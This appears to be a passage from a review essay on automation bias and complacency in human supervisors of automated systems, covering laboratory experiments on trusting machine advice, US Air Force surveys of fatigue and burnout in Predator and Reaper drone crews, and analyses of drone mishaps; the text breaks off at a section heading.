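In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Volunteers did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while supervising an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, they had to notice and correct it.

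For some volunteers, the system always caught the same share of faults, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 percent for people whose system kept changing. Average reliability was about the same in both groups, so the steadiness seems to have caused the difference.

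When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they noticed failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability was steady. They were evidently able to monitor the gauges, but gave them less attention when they had other work. This complicates the advice to give bored operators more to do. A drone pilot with an extra planning task may stay more alert but check the autopilot less often.

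Even the better system in this experiment missed one fault in eight. A weapon that performed so badly would probably keep its crew suspicious, so the experiment can't show how often people would miss the failures of a system that is right 99 times in 100. Nobody would make a real weapon less reliable to keep its crew attentive, but a unit could get some of the same benefit by simulating failures at unpredictable times in training.

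### A single model of complacency and bias

Researchers used to study automation complacency mainly in people who monitored machines, and automation bias mainly in people who received advice from them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both sets of experiments and proposed one model centered on attention.

The model starts with a person's tendency to be complacent, which depends on features of the machine, such as its reliability and consistency, and on the person's experience and attitude to technology. The tendency affects behaviour mostly when other tasks compete for attention. The person then checks the machine's work less, either by consulting fewer sources or by looking at them without taking them in. If the machine is right, the person learns that this much checking was enough, and the tendency grows. If the machine fails and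 the person notices, trust falls and checking increases again.

A machine failure that the person does not notice can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an air-defence operator overlooks a missile that the computer has not flagged. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves the software's labelling of a farm vehicle as a rocket launcher.

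Reviewers may look at images without taking anything in. Even if a log shows that a reviewer opened every image for a proposal, an auditor can't tell from it whether the reviewer would have noticed a child in one of them.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, directly compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice. People ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly several times in a row, then without warning gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. This result probably applies best when the operator can tell that advice is missing. If a radar never displays an incoming missile, the operator has no sign that anything is missing.

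In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the whole idea of complacency. A person who checks a machine exactly as often as its error rate warrants will still miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency unless researchers know how often the person should have looked. This objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which counted missed faults but not glances at the gauges. The 2010 model includes so many influences that almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards.

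### Missile and aircraft decisions

Mary Cummings tested an early prototype of an aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight. The test showed a potential for automation bias, and people did not necessarily perform better with more automation. Although the prototype was rough, the result is a reason to test whether reviewers do better when they see only the evidence than when they also see a recommendation.

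*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a much larger experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

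People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as adding time pressure, so time alone may not account for the difference.

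The experiment measured willingness to change an answer, which is not the same as automation bias. Someone who corrected a mistake on good advice counted the same as someone who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Taking advice was also sensible for many participants. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing. Those who got all five right changed their answers to follow an AI 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

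The most recent version of this experiment tested people closer to serving personnel. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also been to university. They compared only the easier rounds, in which a person could see enough to work out the right answer.

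Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. The rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent when counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, whereas testing made little difference to the public's answers.

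Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but other explanations are hard to rule out. Cadets scored 77 percent in the practice rounds and the public 52 percent, so cadets had better reason to trust their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

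Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. The totals cast doubt on whether these rates are strong evidence of distrust. The researchers write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The cadets had 1,180 easier rounds between them, and an AI advised them in about four out of nine, or roughly 520. Since the advice was right or wrong at random and there were only two possible answers, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in about 260 of these. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

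Neither experiment tests how trust grows over months of good performance. The AI was right about half the time, and after the practice rounds people did not learn whether their answers were correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' rate might not stay low after a year with software that almost never failed. The cadets also completed the survey in a median of 12 minutes, with nobody's life at stake. It reproduces little of the pressure behind the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 or the target approvals that journalists have reported from Gaza.

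### Telling tiredness from trust

Reviewers can approve a bad target because they are tired or because they trust the software too much. A tired reviewer may examine the picture and miss what is wrong with it, while an overly trusting one may not examine it at all. More sleep might help the tired reviewer but would do little to correct excessive trust.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied both influences together in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (2011). They trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions. An alarm sounded at every fault, and an aid then proposed a diagnosis, which the student could check by opening the relevant readings and graphs. The aid only diagnosed the fault for half the students, while for the others it also carried out the repair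 once they confirmed it.

Each student did one session by day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available in the middle three. The researchers warned the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half the students encountered this error by day and half at night.

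The sleep-deprived students were more careful when using the aid and less prone to complacency and automation bias. They diagnosed faults as accurately as they did by day, and with the aid, more than 98 percent of diagnoses were correct in both sessions. But they did worse on secondary tasks, such as recording carbon dioxide levels every minute, and their performance was more likely to decline when they went back to working without the aid. They seem to have maintained their performance on the main task at the expense of less important work, as Hockey's theory of effort predicts.

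In an earlier experiment by Hockey and colleagues, people supervising a similar kind of system after a night without sleep also kept up their main task, but they sampled less information while monitoring the system. This differs from Reichenbach's result, but the two may be compatible. Reichenbach's students had an alarm to tell them when to concentrate and an explicit warning that the aid could be wrong, while people who are only monitoring a system have to decide for themselves when to look. A tired target reviewer who considers one proposal at a time might therefore check it carefully, while a tired drone pilot might look at the instruments less often.

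The finding that students took greater care at night needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of how many followed it is based on just 16 people at night and 16 by day. One night awake also had a modest effect on alertness. Students tested at night had an average reaction time of 309 milliseconds in a simple test, compared with 293 by day. Crews who lose some sleep every night for weeks may not be able to compensate in the same way.

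Sleep loss can harm judgement even when no machine is giving advice. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) describes a test of 49 West Point cadets, 21 of whom went without sleep between two sessions a day apart. The task required fast categorisation, of the kind a soldier uses to tell an enemy from a civilian. The rested cadets improved by the second session, while sleep loss impaired this kind of thinking in the others. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports a Washington State University experiment suggesting that sleep-deprived people also have trouble adapting to the unexpected. A tired reviewer might therefore open every image and still approve the first wrong recommendation from a machine that has always been right.

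Tiredness from the task itself does not reliably make people depend more on a machine either, since the University of Central Florida students relied on the automation less as their watch went on. Tired people may, however, check the machine as often as before but less well.

A unit could distinguish tiredness from too much trust in the software by occasionally giving reviewers cases without a recommendation. If a reviewer's accuracy on these cases falls during a night shift, tiredness is the likely cause. If it stays steady but the reviewer misses the software's mistakes, too much trust is more likely. Both could be present, so the unit would need to compare rested and tired reviewers on cases with and without recommendations.

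### What an agreement rate hides

Armed forces can easily count how often reviewers approve the software's recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80 of the errors while a careless one catches 40. If neither rejects any good recommendations, the careful reviewer approves 920 and the careless one 960. A commander who knew how many recommendations were wrong, and that neither reviewer rejected good ones, could tell the two apart by their approval counts.

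Real reviewers also reject some good recommendations by mistake. The table adds 40 such mistakes to the careless reviewer's record. It also includes a third person, who rejects 8 percent of recommendations at random without looking at any of them.

| Reviewer | Good recommendations approved | Bad recommendations approved | Total approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
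| Careful | 900 | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| Careless | 860 | 60 | 920 | 6.5% |
| Rejects at random | 828 | 92 | 920 | 10% |

The careful reviewer, the careless reviewer and the reviewer who looks at nothing all agree with the software 92 percent of the time. The careless reviewer approves three times as many errors as the careful one, and the reviewer who looks at nothing approves more than four times as many.

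A commander who sees the agreement rate rise from 92 to 96 percent can't tell whether the software has improved or the checking has got worse. If the software improves and makes only 50 errors, the careful reviewer catches 40 of them and approves 960 recommendations in all. A careless reviewer who works with the old software and rejects no correct recommendations also approves 960.

A commander who wants to know how carefully reviewers check recommendations needs to test them on cases with known answers. If the cases include 20 bad recommendations, the careful reviewer should catch about 16 and the careless one about eight. Rechecking 100 approvals chosen at random is less informative, because it would turn up about two errors by the careful reviewer and six or seven by the careless one, and chance could easily hide that difference. The test cases also have to resemble the software's real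 mistakes. A reviewer who spots a school bus labelled as a tank may still miss the error when a civilian lorry of a model the enemy also uses is labelled as a military one.

### When following the machine makes sense

A reviewer who agrees with most of a machine's recommendations may be reviewing them well. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, points out that automation bias hardly matters in practice if the machine is always right. He also summarises research in which people with an automated aid did better than people without one while the aid worked, but worse when it made a mistake. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

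A less attentive reviewer with better software can also approve fewer errors than a careful reviewer with worse software. If the software makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer who catches 40 percent of them approves six, compared with the 20 approved by the careful reviewer in the example.

Distrusting the software can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose the software is correct on 90 percent of the targets it proposes, a reviewer working alone would be correct on 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 proposals they would disagree 260 times, and the software would be right in 180 of those cases. A reviewer who always followed their own judgement would make 800 correct decisions, compared with 900 for one who approved everything.

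But the reviewer who approves everything also authorises 100 wrong strikes, compared with 20 for the reviewer who follows their own judgement. Fewer correct decisions may be acceptable if the remaining mistakes kill fewer civilians. Rejecting a valid target can be more dangerous in air defence, where the target may be a missile on its way to a city. An operator who has seen the system raise several false alarms has some reason to doubt it, but could be killed if they dismiss a real one.

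These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the person and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both judge the same blurred image, they will tend to be wrong about the same targets. Even a careful reviewer would then catch fewer errors than an 80 percent success rate suggests. A second source, such as a different sensor or a report from someone on the ground, would probably help more than asking the reviewer to look harder.

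## Field studies and surveys of serving crews

Serving crews return to the same screens for months, on shifts that rotate through the night, while volunteers in simulator studies go home after a few hours. US Air Force researchers began surveying Predator crews in 2004 and found them far more fatigued than crews who flew aboard a comparable aircraft. The drone crews also reacted more slowly at the end of a shift than at the start. Shift work and a shortage of crews probably explain more of this than monotony or the violence on the screen, but the studies were not designed to separate the causes.

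### The Nellis study

For *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Thompson, Lopez and colleagues tested Predator crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005, while they were supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Thirty people volunteered and 28 finished: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff. This small group included a large share of the Air Force's Predator crews on those missions. The squadron had been working around the clock at wartime pace for more than 1,000 days. Its day, evening and night shifts each lasted eight and a half hours. Pilots moved to a different shift every one or two weeks, and sensor operators every three months.

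Each person took a set of tests just before and just after a shift. The pilots also flew a simulator before and after another shift.

| Test | What the person did | Change from the start to the end of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Pressed a button whenever a number appeared, for ten minutes | Average response 10.9% slower |
| Arithmetic | Judged whether sums such as 5 + 3 − 4 came to more or less than five | 5.1% fewer correct answers a minute |
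| Piloting | Descended, sped up and turned, all at steady rates | Airspeed error up 185%, altitude error down 16%, no reliable change in heading error |
| Mood | Rated how well 65 adjectives described their feelings | Less vigour, more fatigue and confusion |

Slowing by 10.9 percent adds about 27 milliseconds for someone who normally responds in a quarter of a second. A delay that short hardly matters to a drone crew, but the test is useful because it is sensitive to loss of sleep. Reactions slowed most on the night shift. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that someone finishing a night shift was about 40 milliseconds slower than someone finishing a day shift whose reactions had been equally fast at the start.

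The results only partly support the researchers' explanation that lapses of attention caused the slowing. The slowest tenth of responses slowed by 17.8 percent, as they would if attention sometimes lapsed. But the fastest tenth also slowed, by 7.1 percent, and the number of lapses, which the researchers defined as responses that took more than half a second, did not reliably rise. People whose attention lapses only occasionally should still respond at full speed the rest of the time. The crews seem to have become slower in general, with a few responses much slower than the rest.

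The simulator results are harder to interpret. The display showed the pilots how fast their altitude and heading were changing, but they had to work out for themselves how fast their speed was changing. Thompson and colleagues suggest that tiredness harmed this more demanding part of the task, while practice may have hidden its effect on the rest. The test involved at most 12 pilots and one short manoeuvre flown by hand. The results may apply to a tired pilot landing a Predator by hand, but they are much less relevant to one whose aircraft is circling on autopilot.

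At the start of a shift, the crews did as well on arithmetic and reaction-time tests as rested pilots in other studies, although they reported more fatigue and worse mood. Perhaps they could sustain an effort for ten minutes but not for eight hours, as Hockey's theory would predict. Or the questionnaires may have measured something other than poor alertness, such as low morale. A ten-minute test with a signal every few seconds cannot distinguish these explanations.

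The study also had no comparison group tested before and after a different kind of shift. Office workers might slow down as much over eight hours, and anyone tested at the end of a working day may be distracted by the thought of going home. The result is therefore a fair measure of how much these crews slowed down, but it doesn't show how much of the slowing came from supervising an aircraft.

### Sleep

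Shift-work sleep disorder is insomnia or excessive sleepiness caused by working hours that conflict with the body clock. At Nellis, 15 of the 28 participants (53.6 percent) met the researchers' criteria for it, compared with three of 44 crew members (6.8 percent) from the E-3 Sentry, or AWACS. The E-3 is a crewed radar aircraft whose crews also deploy often and for long periods.

The researchers identified cases from a questionnaire, without a doctor's diagnosis. The questionnaire covered fatigue, sleep, time with family and friends, and use of caffeine and tobacco, and a fatigue score counted as abnormal if it was more than two standard deviations from the AWACS average. Few AWACS crew could therefore have had an abnormal score on any one scale. The threshold does not account for the difference between the groups, because Predator crews as rested as the AWACS crews would also have produced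 few cases. But this method makes 54 percent a poor estimate of how many had the disorder, and it makes the researchers' comparison with published rates for other shift workers doubtful.

The crews averaged 7.2 hours of sleep a day according to their own logs and 7.1 according to wrist monitors, which gave usable data for 19 people. Thompson and colleagues then adjusted the logged hours for quality, counting "moderate" sleep as two-thirds of its length and "poor" sleep as one-third. This lowered the averages to between 4.4 and 5.6 hours, and the researchers suggested that the crews were partly deprived of sleep. However, the study does not show that nine hours of moderate sleep is worth only six hours of excellent sleep.

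The wrist monitors gave better evidence of disturbed sleep. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, averaged 71 percent among people who changed shifts quickly and 58 percent among those who changed every three months. The slower rotation had the worse figure even though the researchers thought fast rotation was harder on people. But all the pilots were on the fast rotation and all the sensor operators on the slow one, so the study can't separate the effect of the schedule from differences between the two jobs.

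### Boredom at Nellis

Two-thirds of the participants rated their work as at least moderately boring, including 11 of the 12 pilots and 8 of the 13 sensor operators. The difference is unsurprising because pilots have less to do than sensor operators on a quiet orbit.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about boredom at work had slower reactions both before the shift (a correlation of 0.43) and after it (0.42). Their scores had no reliable connection with how much they slowed during the shift, so these correlations are not evidence that boring shifts slowed them down.

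The questionnaire may account for the correlation. Besides boredom, it asked about sleepiness, alertness and concentration, so a sleepy person would tend to score higher and react slowly. When the researchers simply asked people how bored they were overall, the answers were not reliably related to reaction time. Scores on a separate questionnaire about how easily people get bored weren't either, which agrees with the experiments in which personality predicted performance poorly.

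### Comparison with other shift workers

Drone mechanics should have been less tired than drone crews if watching a screen caused most of the fatigue. In *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker*, Thompson and Tvaryanas (2006) surveyed 172 people between October 2004 and May 2005: 31 Predator crew, 26 Predator mechanics, 54 AWACS crew and 61 AWACS mechanics. They expected more fatigue among the AWACS squadron, among mechanics and among people deployed to a war zone.

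None of these expectations was correct. The Predator squadron scored higher on four of the five fatigue questionnaires, and crews and mechanics were about equally tired. People at home bases were as tired as those deployed. The groups slept similar amounts, averaging 6.6 hours a day, and people who slept less did not report more fatigue. Thompson and Tvaryanas concluded that the cause was probably something affecting the whole squadron, such as its workload or a lack of staff.

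This is some of the best evidence against attributing the fatigue to screen work, but it has a serious weakness. All 26 Predator mechanics were in Iraq, and all 61 AWACS mechanics were in Oklahoma. The Predator mechanics may have been tired because they were in a war zone, and the Predator crews because of their jobs. The researchers found no general effect of deployment, but they had little chance of detecting one because only six Predator crew members and no AWACS crew members were deployed.

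The Nellis study covered the same Predator squadron, and the two studies overlapped in time. Some people may well have taken part in both, so the surveys should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### After the schedule changed

The squadron redesigned its schedule after these results. Pilots had been working five days, taking one off, working another five and taking three off, and they changed shifts every week. Under the new schedule, everyone worked six days and took three off, changing shifts once a month. This gave people three days in a row to recover and their body clocks longer to adjust.

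Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008), in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, surveyed the squadron again online in December 2006. Of the 114 people who completed the questionnaire, 66 were pilots or sensor operators who met the study's criteria. The table compares their average scores with those of the 28 people in the Nellis study and the 44 AWACS crew members. Higher scores are worse.

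| Questionnaire | AWACS crew | Predator squadron, 2005 | Predator squadron, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic fatigue | 21.8 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Physical fatigue | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.7 |
| Mental fatigue | 8.9 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Trouble concentrating | 15.1 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Emotional exhaustion | 15.8 | 22.0 | 21.0 |

Fatigue did not fall. The researchers write in their discussion that concentration had worsened, but their statistical comparison showed no difference between the two years.

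The change of schedule may still have helped. The 2006 group was not the same set of people, and no comparison squadron kept the old schedule. If the work had become harder in the meantime, a better schedule could have kept fatigue from rising. The respondents also reported sleeping only 6.4 hours a day, compared with the 7.2 hours the Nellis participants had logged, though people may remember their sleep differently from how they log it each day.

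Nearly half of the 66 scored above 10 out of 24 on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, a standard questionnaire about how likely a person is to doze in everyday situations. The researchers took a score above 10 as a sign that sleepiness could harm a person's work. They also added their own question about the chance of dozing off while sitting in the control station "during a period of high boredom", and 27 people (41 percent) rated that chance as moderate or high.

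The 41 percent figure comes from a question about an imagined situation, and nobody had checked the answers against what happened on shift, so it does not show how many crew members had fallen asleep while flying an armed aircraft. The answers do seem to reflect real sleepiness, because people who gave themselves a moderate or high chance of dozing had about five times the odds of scoring above 10 on the Epworth scale, which measures sleepiness in everyday life. A camera in the control station, or a record of how long crews took to answer messages, would show how often that sleepiness led to sleep.

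### Too few crews

Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a lack of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, while the Air Force required 12.

Running one station for 24 hours on eight-hour shifts takes three crews a day. If each crew works two days in every three, the station needs 4.5 crews before allowing for leave, illness, training and relief during breaks. At full strength, the squadron would have had 7.5 more crews per station to cover these needs, but it actually had 2.3.

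The researchers also used software to predict how effective people would be under four schedules, all with six days of work and three off. Changing shifts every month was about as good as working permanent nights, if the night workers kept the same sleeping hours on their days off. Changing shifts every two days was worse, and so was working permanent nights but returning to a normal day on days off. About 40 percent of the crew members said they rarely or never kept their workday sleeping hours on days off. None of the schedules beat the existing one, and all had too many night shifts in a row. The squadron did not have enough people to try anything with more days off.

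This is a good argument that the schedule alone could not solve the problem, but it doesn't prove that more crews would have. Nobody surveyed a Predator squadron that had its full 12 crews per station. The software also based its predictions on sleep and time of day, not on how boring or demanding the work was, so those predictions could not have shown that monotony was the cause.

Flying hours are a poor way to detect this kind of strain. A pilot on the old schedule was on shift for roughly 180 hours every 30 days, but the Nellis pilots had averaged only 51 hours of flying. All of them were within the Air Force's limits, and those who flew more did not report more fatigue. If anything, they felt slightly fresher at the start of a shift. A limit on flying time doesn't account for briefings, desk work, night duty or disturbed sleep, so a squadron can obey it while its people become exhausted.

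### Burnout across twelve squadrons

Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011), in *Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force Active Duty and National*, surveyed 426 Predator and Reaper pilots and sensor operators from 12 squadrons, whereas the Nellis work involved only one. Eight were active-duty squadrons, whose members serve full time, and four belonged to the National Guard or the Reserve. Participants filled in the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that measures emotional exhaustion, cynicism about work and a sense of being effective at it. The researchers classed exhaustion or cynicism as high at 20 or more out of 30, and the sense of effectiveness as low at 12 or less out of 36.

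| | Active duty (296 people) | Guard and Reserve (130 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional exhaustion | 26% | 14% |
| High cynicism | 16% | 7% |
| Low sense of effectiveness | 5% | 2% |
| Blamed shift work for a moderate or large amount of their stress | 53% | 52% |
| Operated drones for 51 hours a week or more | 57% | 20% |

About twice as many active-duty operators as Guard and Reserve operators were highly exhausted, but the two groups complained equally about shift work. The longer active-duty working week is therefore a more likely reason for the difference than the shifts. However, the percentages for active-duty working hours add up to 109, so the 57 percent reported for longer weeks must be wrong or include some double counting. If the percentages for shorter weeks are correct, the true figure is 48 percent, which is still more than twice the figure for the Guard and Reserve.

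The two groups also differed in age. About half of the Guard and Reserve operators were over 40, compared with about a fifth of those on active duty. Active-duty operators were more likely to complain about remote bases, unclear prospects of promotion and a job they had not chosen. Some had trained to fly crewed aircraft and wanted to go back to them. Such a pilot may score high on cynicism for that reason alone, even if well rested.

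Ouma and colleagues had decided that a difference in average scores would be important only if it reached half a standard deviation. The differences were 0.42 for exhaustion and 0.37 for cynicism, so neither met this threshold. The cut-offs make the contrast look sharper because they count only people with extreme scores. A commander who wants to find the crew members most in need of relief may care more about those people than about the average. But the researchers chose the cut-offs, which do not mark the point at which exhaustion begins to affect a person's work. The survey did not test attention or performance.

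The most common complaints were long hours, shift work, awkward equipment, inefficient computer commands and the difficulty of fighting a war while living at home. Witnessing violence was not among the top sources of stress, but Ouma and colleagues warn that some individuals may find it very stressful, which an average across 426 people could easily obscure.

### Twelve-hour shifts

A decade after the resurvey, at least one squadron, a special operations unit, still reported having too few people for its missions. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) covers 72 of the unit's Reaper pilots and sensor operators. Leaders in the command often waived the normal limits on consecutive flying hours to keep the aircraft in the air. Crew members filled in questionnaires before and after a mission and gave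 an interview during it.

The researchers recommended eight-hour shifts instead of 12-hour ones, a shorter working week and more staff. These recommendations depend on one another, because without extra crews, shorter shifts would reduce fatigue within a shift but leave less time to recover between shifts. Suppose a unit has six crews for one control station. With 12-hour shifts, it needs two crews a day, so each crew works one day in three. With eight-hour shifts, it needs three crews a day, so each crew works every other day. The total hours are the same, but people lose full days off and commute more often.

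Eight hours may be too long for a night watch. Thompson and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Barnes and Matz, who compared Army drone operators on flights of eight to ten hours with operators on three-hour flights. At night, performance declined only on the longer flights, where operators found fewer targets and reacted more slowly. But operators preferred longer turns at the controls because they felt they understood events on the ground better. Shorter turns mean more handovers, and each new operator has to catch up.

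The special operations study cannot show how much of the crews' fatigue was due to understaffing. The researchers chose the squadron because it was short of people, so its crews may have been much more tired than most. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have needed to compare the squadron with a similar one that had enough staff, or with itself after it had recruited more.

### Hours, monotony and violence

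The surveys give stronger evidence that long hours and understaffing cause exhaustion than that monotony does. The squadron was still short of crews after it changed its schedule, and fatigue stayed high. Active-duty operators worked longer weeks than Guard and Reserve operators and were more exhausted. Crews also listed hours and shift work among their top complaints. Each finding could have another explanation, but it is unlikely that all three have separate ones.

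Monotony probably adds somewhat to pilots' fatigue. Pilots were more likely than sensor operators to call their work boring, and in the 2006 resurvey they had slightly more mental fatigue after Tvaryanas and colleagues adjusted for sleep quality and time in shift work. But the two groups did not differ in overall fatigue or sleepiness. If monotony were the main cause, pilots should have been clearly more tired than sensor operators.

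These questionnaires are also better at detecting exhaustion than passive fatigue. Someone who has disengaged during a quiet watch may feel fresh an hour after leaving it, so a questionnaire about the past two weeks, such as the one in the resurvey, could miss the problem. The weak survey evidence for monotony suggests that it affects crews mostly while they are watching, whereas the effects of long hours and poor sleep persist after the watch ends. This is consistent with the experiments in which attention declined during a quiet watch.

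There is even less evidence on the effect of watching violence. A sensor operator has to keep the camera on a target during a strike and afterwards, when the damage and the dead are visible. If watching this were a major cause of exhaustion, sensor operators might be more exhausted than pilots, but in the resurvey they were not. The comparison is weak, though, because pilots see the same video and also release the weapon.

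Even if violence does not exhaust most crews, it could still affect attention, because an operator who keeps thinking about an earlier strike has less attention for the road on the screen. Thompson and colleagues tested attention but did not compare shifts with and without strikes, while Ouma and colleagues asked about the stress of combat but did not test attention. Researchers could combine the two approaches by testing the same people before and after many shifts and recording how well they had slept, how long each shift lasted, how much of it was quiet and whether it included a strike. With enough shifts per person, they could estimate the effect of each factor.

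### Who answers and what they admit

A survey with many volunteers can still be misleading. Tvaryanas and colleagues do not give a response rate. If the squadron had 132 pilots and sensor operators, exactly half of them answered. The share of the squadron at risk of dozing off would then be 20 percent if it included only the 27 people who said they might, and 70 percent if it also included everyone who didn't answer. The true figure would probably be well between these extremes, but it is hard to guess whether tired people are more likely to respond because they want to complain or less likely because they are too tired to fill in a form.

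Commanders invited people to take part in the resurvey and the burnout survey, which may have raised the response rate but also gave participants a reason to consider how commanders would use their answers. Some may have exaggerated their fatigue to get more staff or a better schedule, and others may have understated it because pilots can be grounded for medical reasons. Both surveys were anonymous, which reduces these problems but does not eliminate them.

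The choice of comparison group also matters. Compared with AWACS crews, the Predator crews look exhausted. The Guard and Reserve operators in the burnout survey are a closer match because they fly the same aircraft, and the gap there is smaller. Measuring the effect of supervision itself would require a comparison with drone crews who had normal hours, full staffing and the same quiet screens, which neither group provides.

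### Other kinds of drone and newer automation

These results come from American crews who operated large aircraft and worked far from the fighting, and data collection ended in 2017. The results apply poorly to the war in Ukraine, where many pilots steer small explosive drones by hand while wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view. These pilots are busy throughout each short flight and are often close enough to the front to come under attack. Danger, broken sleep and high demand could all exhaust them, but the monotony of supervising a machine is unlikely to be the main cause of their fatigue while they are flying.

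Other Ukrainian operators have jobs more like those in the American surveys. Crews that watch a stretch of road through a reconnaissance drone do similar work, though usually in much worse conditions. An operator who directs several drones through Swarmer's software is supervising automation in the full sense. A survey that grouped all these people as "drone operators" would have averages that described none of them, so researchers should record how much time each person spends steering, watching or approving.

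Newer automation may change the American results less than one might expect, because the Nellis crews already left most take-offs and landings to others and spent most of their time on the long middle part of the mission, as Reaper crews still do. Controlling several aircraft at once would be a bigger change. An understaffed squadron could cover its missions with fewer people on each shift and give the rest more time to sleep. But if commanders used the spare crews to fly more missions, everyone would work the same hours and have more aircraft to watch.

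## Accident and combat investigations

Surveys show that many drone crews are tired, and accident records give some evidence that tired crews have more accidents. US Air Force investigators listed fatigue as a possible factor in about one in seven mishaps with remotely piloted aircraft, compared with one in 28 for other aircraft. Part of that gap probably comes from the way the Air Force investigates severe accidents. Combat investigators seldom blame fatigue. In the best-known cases of crews firing at the wrong target, the people involved were mostly badly informed, too busy or too ready to believe a machine.

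### Counting human causes

In 2006, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable analysed 221 mishaps with American military drones over ten years and found human causes in about 60 percent. In an analysis of military drone accidents published by the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, the share with human causes ranged from 21 to 68 percent, depending on the aircraft. For most types, electrical or mechanical failure was the more common cause. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, found a human factor in 42 of 77 accidents with medium and large drones, or 55 percent.

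Human causes of accidents can include skipped checklists, confusing alarms and poor pilot training by a squadron, as well as lapses of attention. Many of the accidents that Grindley and colleagues reviewed involved poor decisions, which tended to occur alongside an "adverse mental state", a category that covers stress, distraction and overconfidence as well as mental fatigue. Poor decisions also tended to occur alongside problems in the technology, so some of these crews may have been alert but misled by their equipment.

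Lack of practice is another possible cause. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40 percent of mishaps with the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, to human error in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17 percent in the previous three years. Crews were flying fewer hours by then, so human error should have become less common if exhaustion from flying were the main problem. The rise better fits Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, although changes in training or in how investigators assigned blame could also explain it.

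Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, tried to separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the control station by comparing the Predator and the Reaper, which the Air Force flew from the same kind of station. Over its lifetime, the Predator had 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and the Reaper had 4.58, but crews made much the same kinds of mistake with both aircraft in 88 mishaps involving human error between 2006 and 2011. Taranto concluded that standards for human performance should depend on the control station, not the aircraft. However, the crews of the two aircraft probably also had similar training, shifts and staffing, any of which could have produced similar mistakes.

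### How investigators code a lapse

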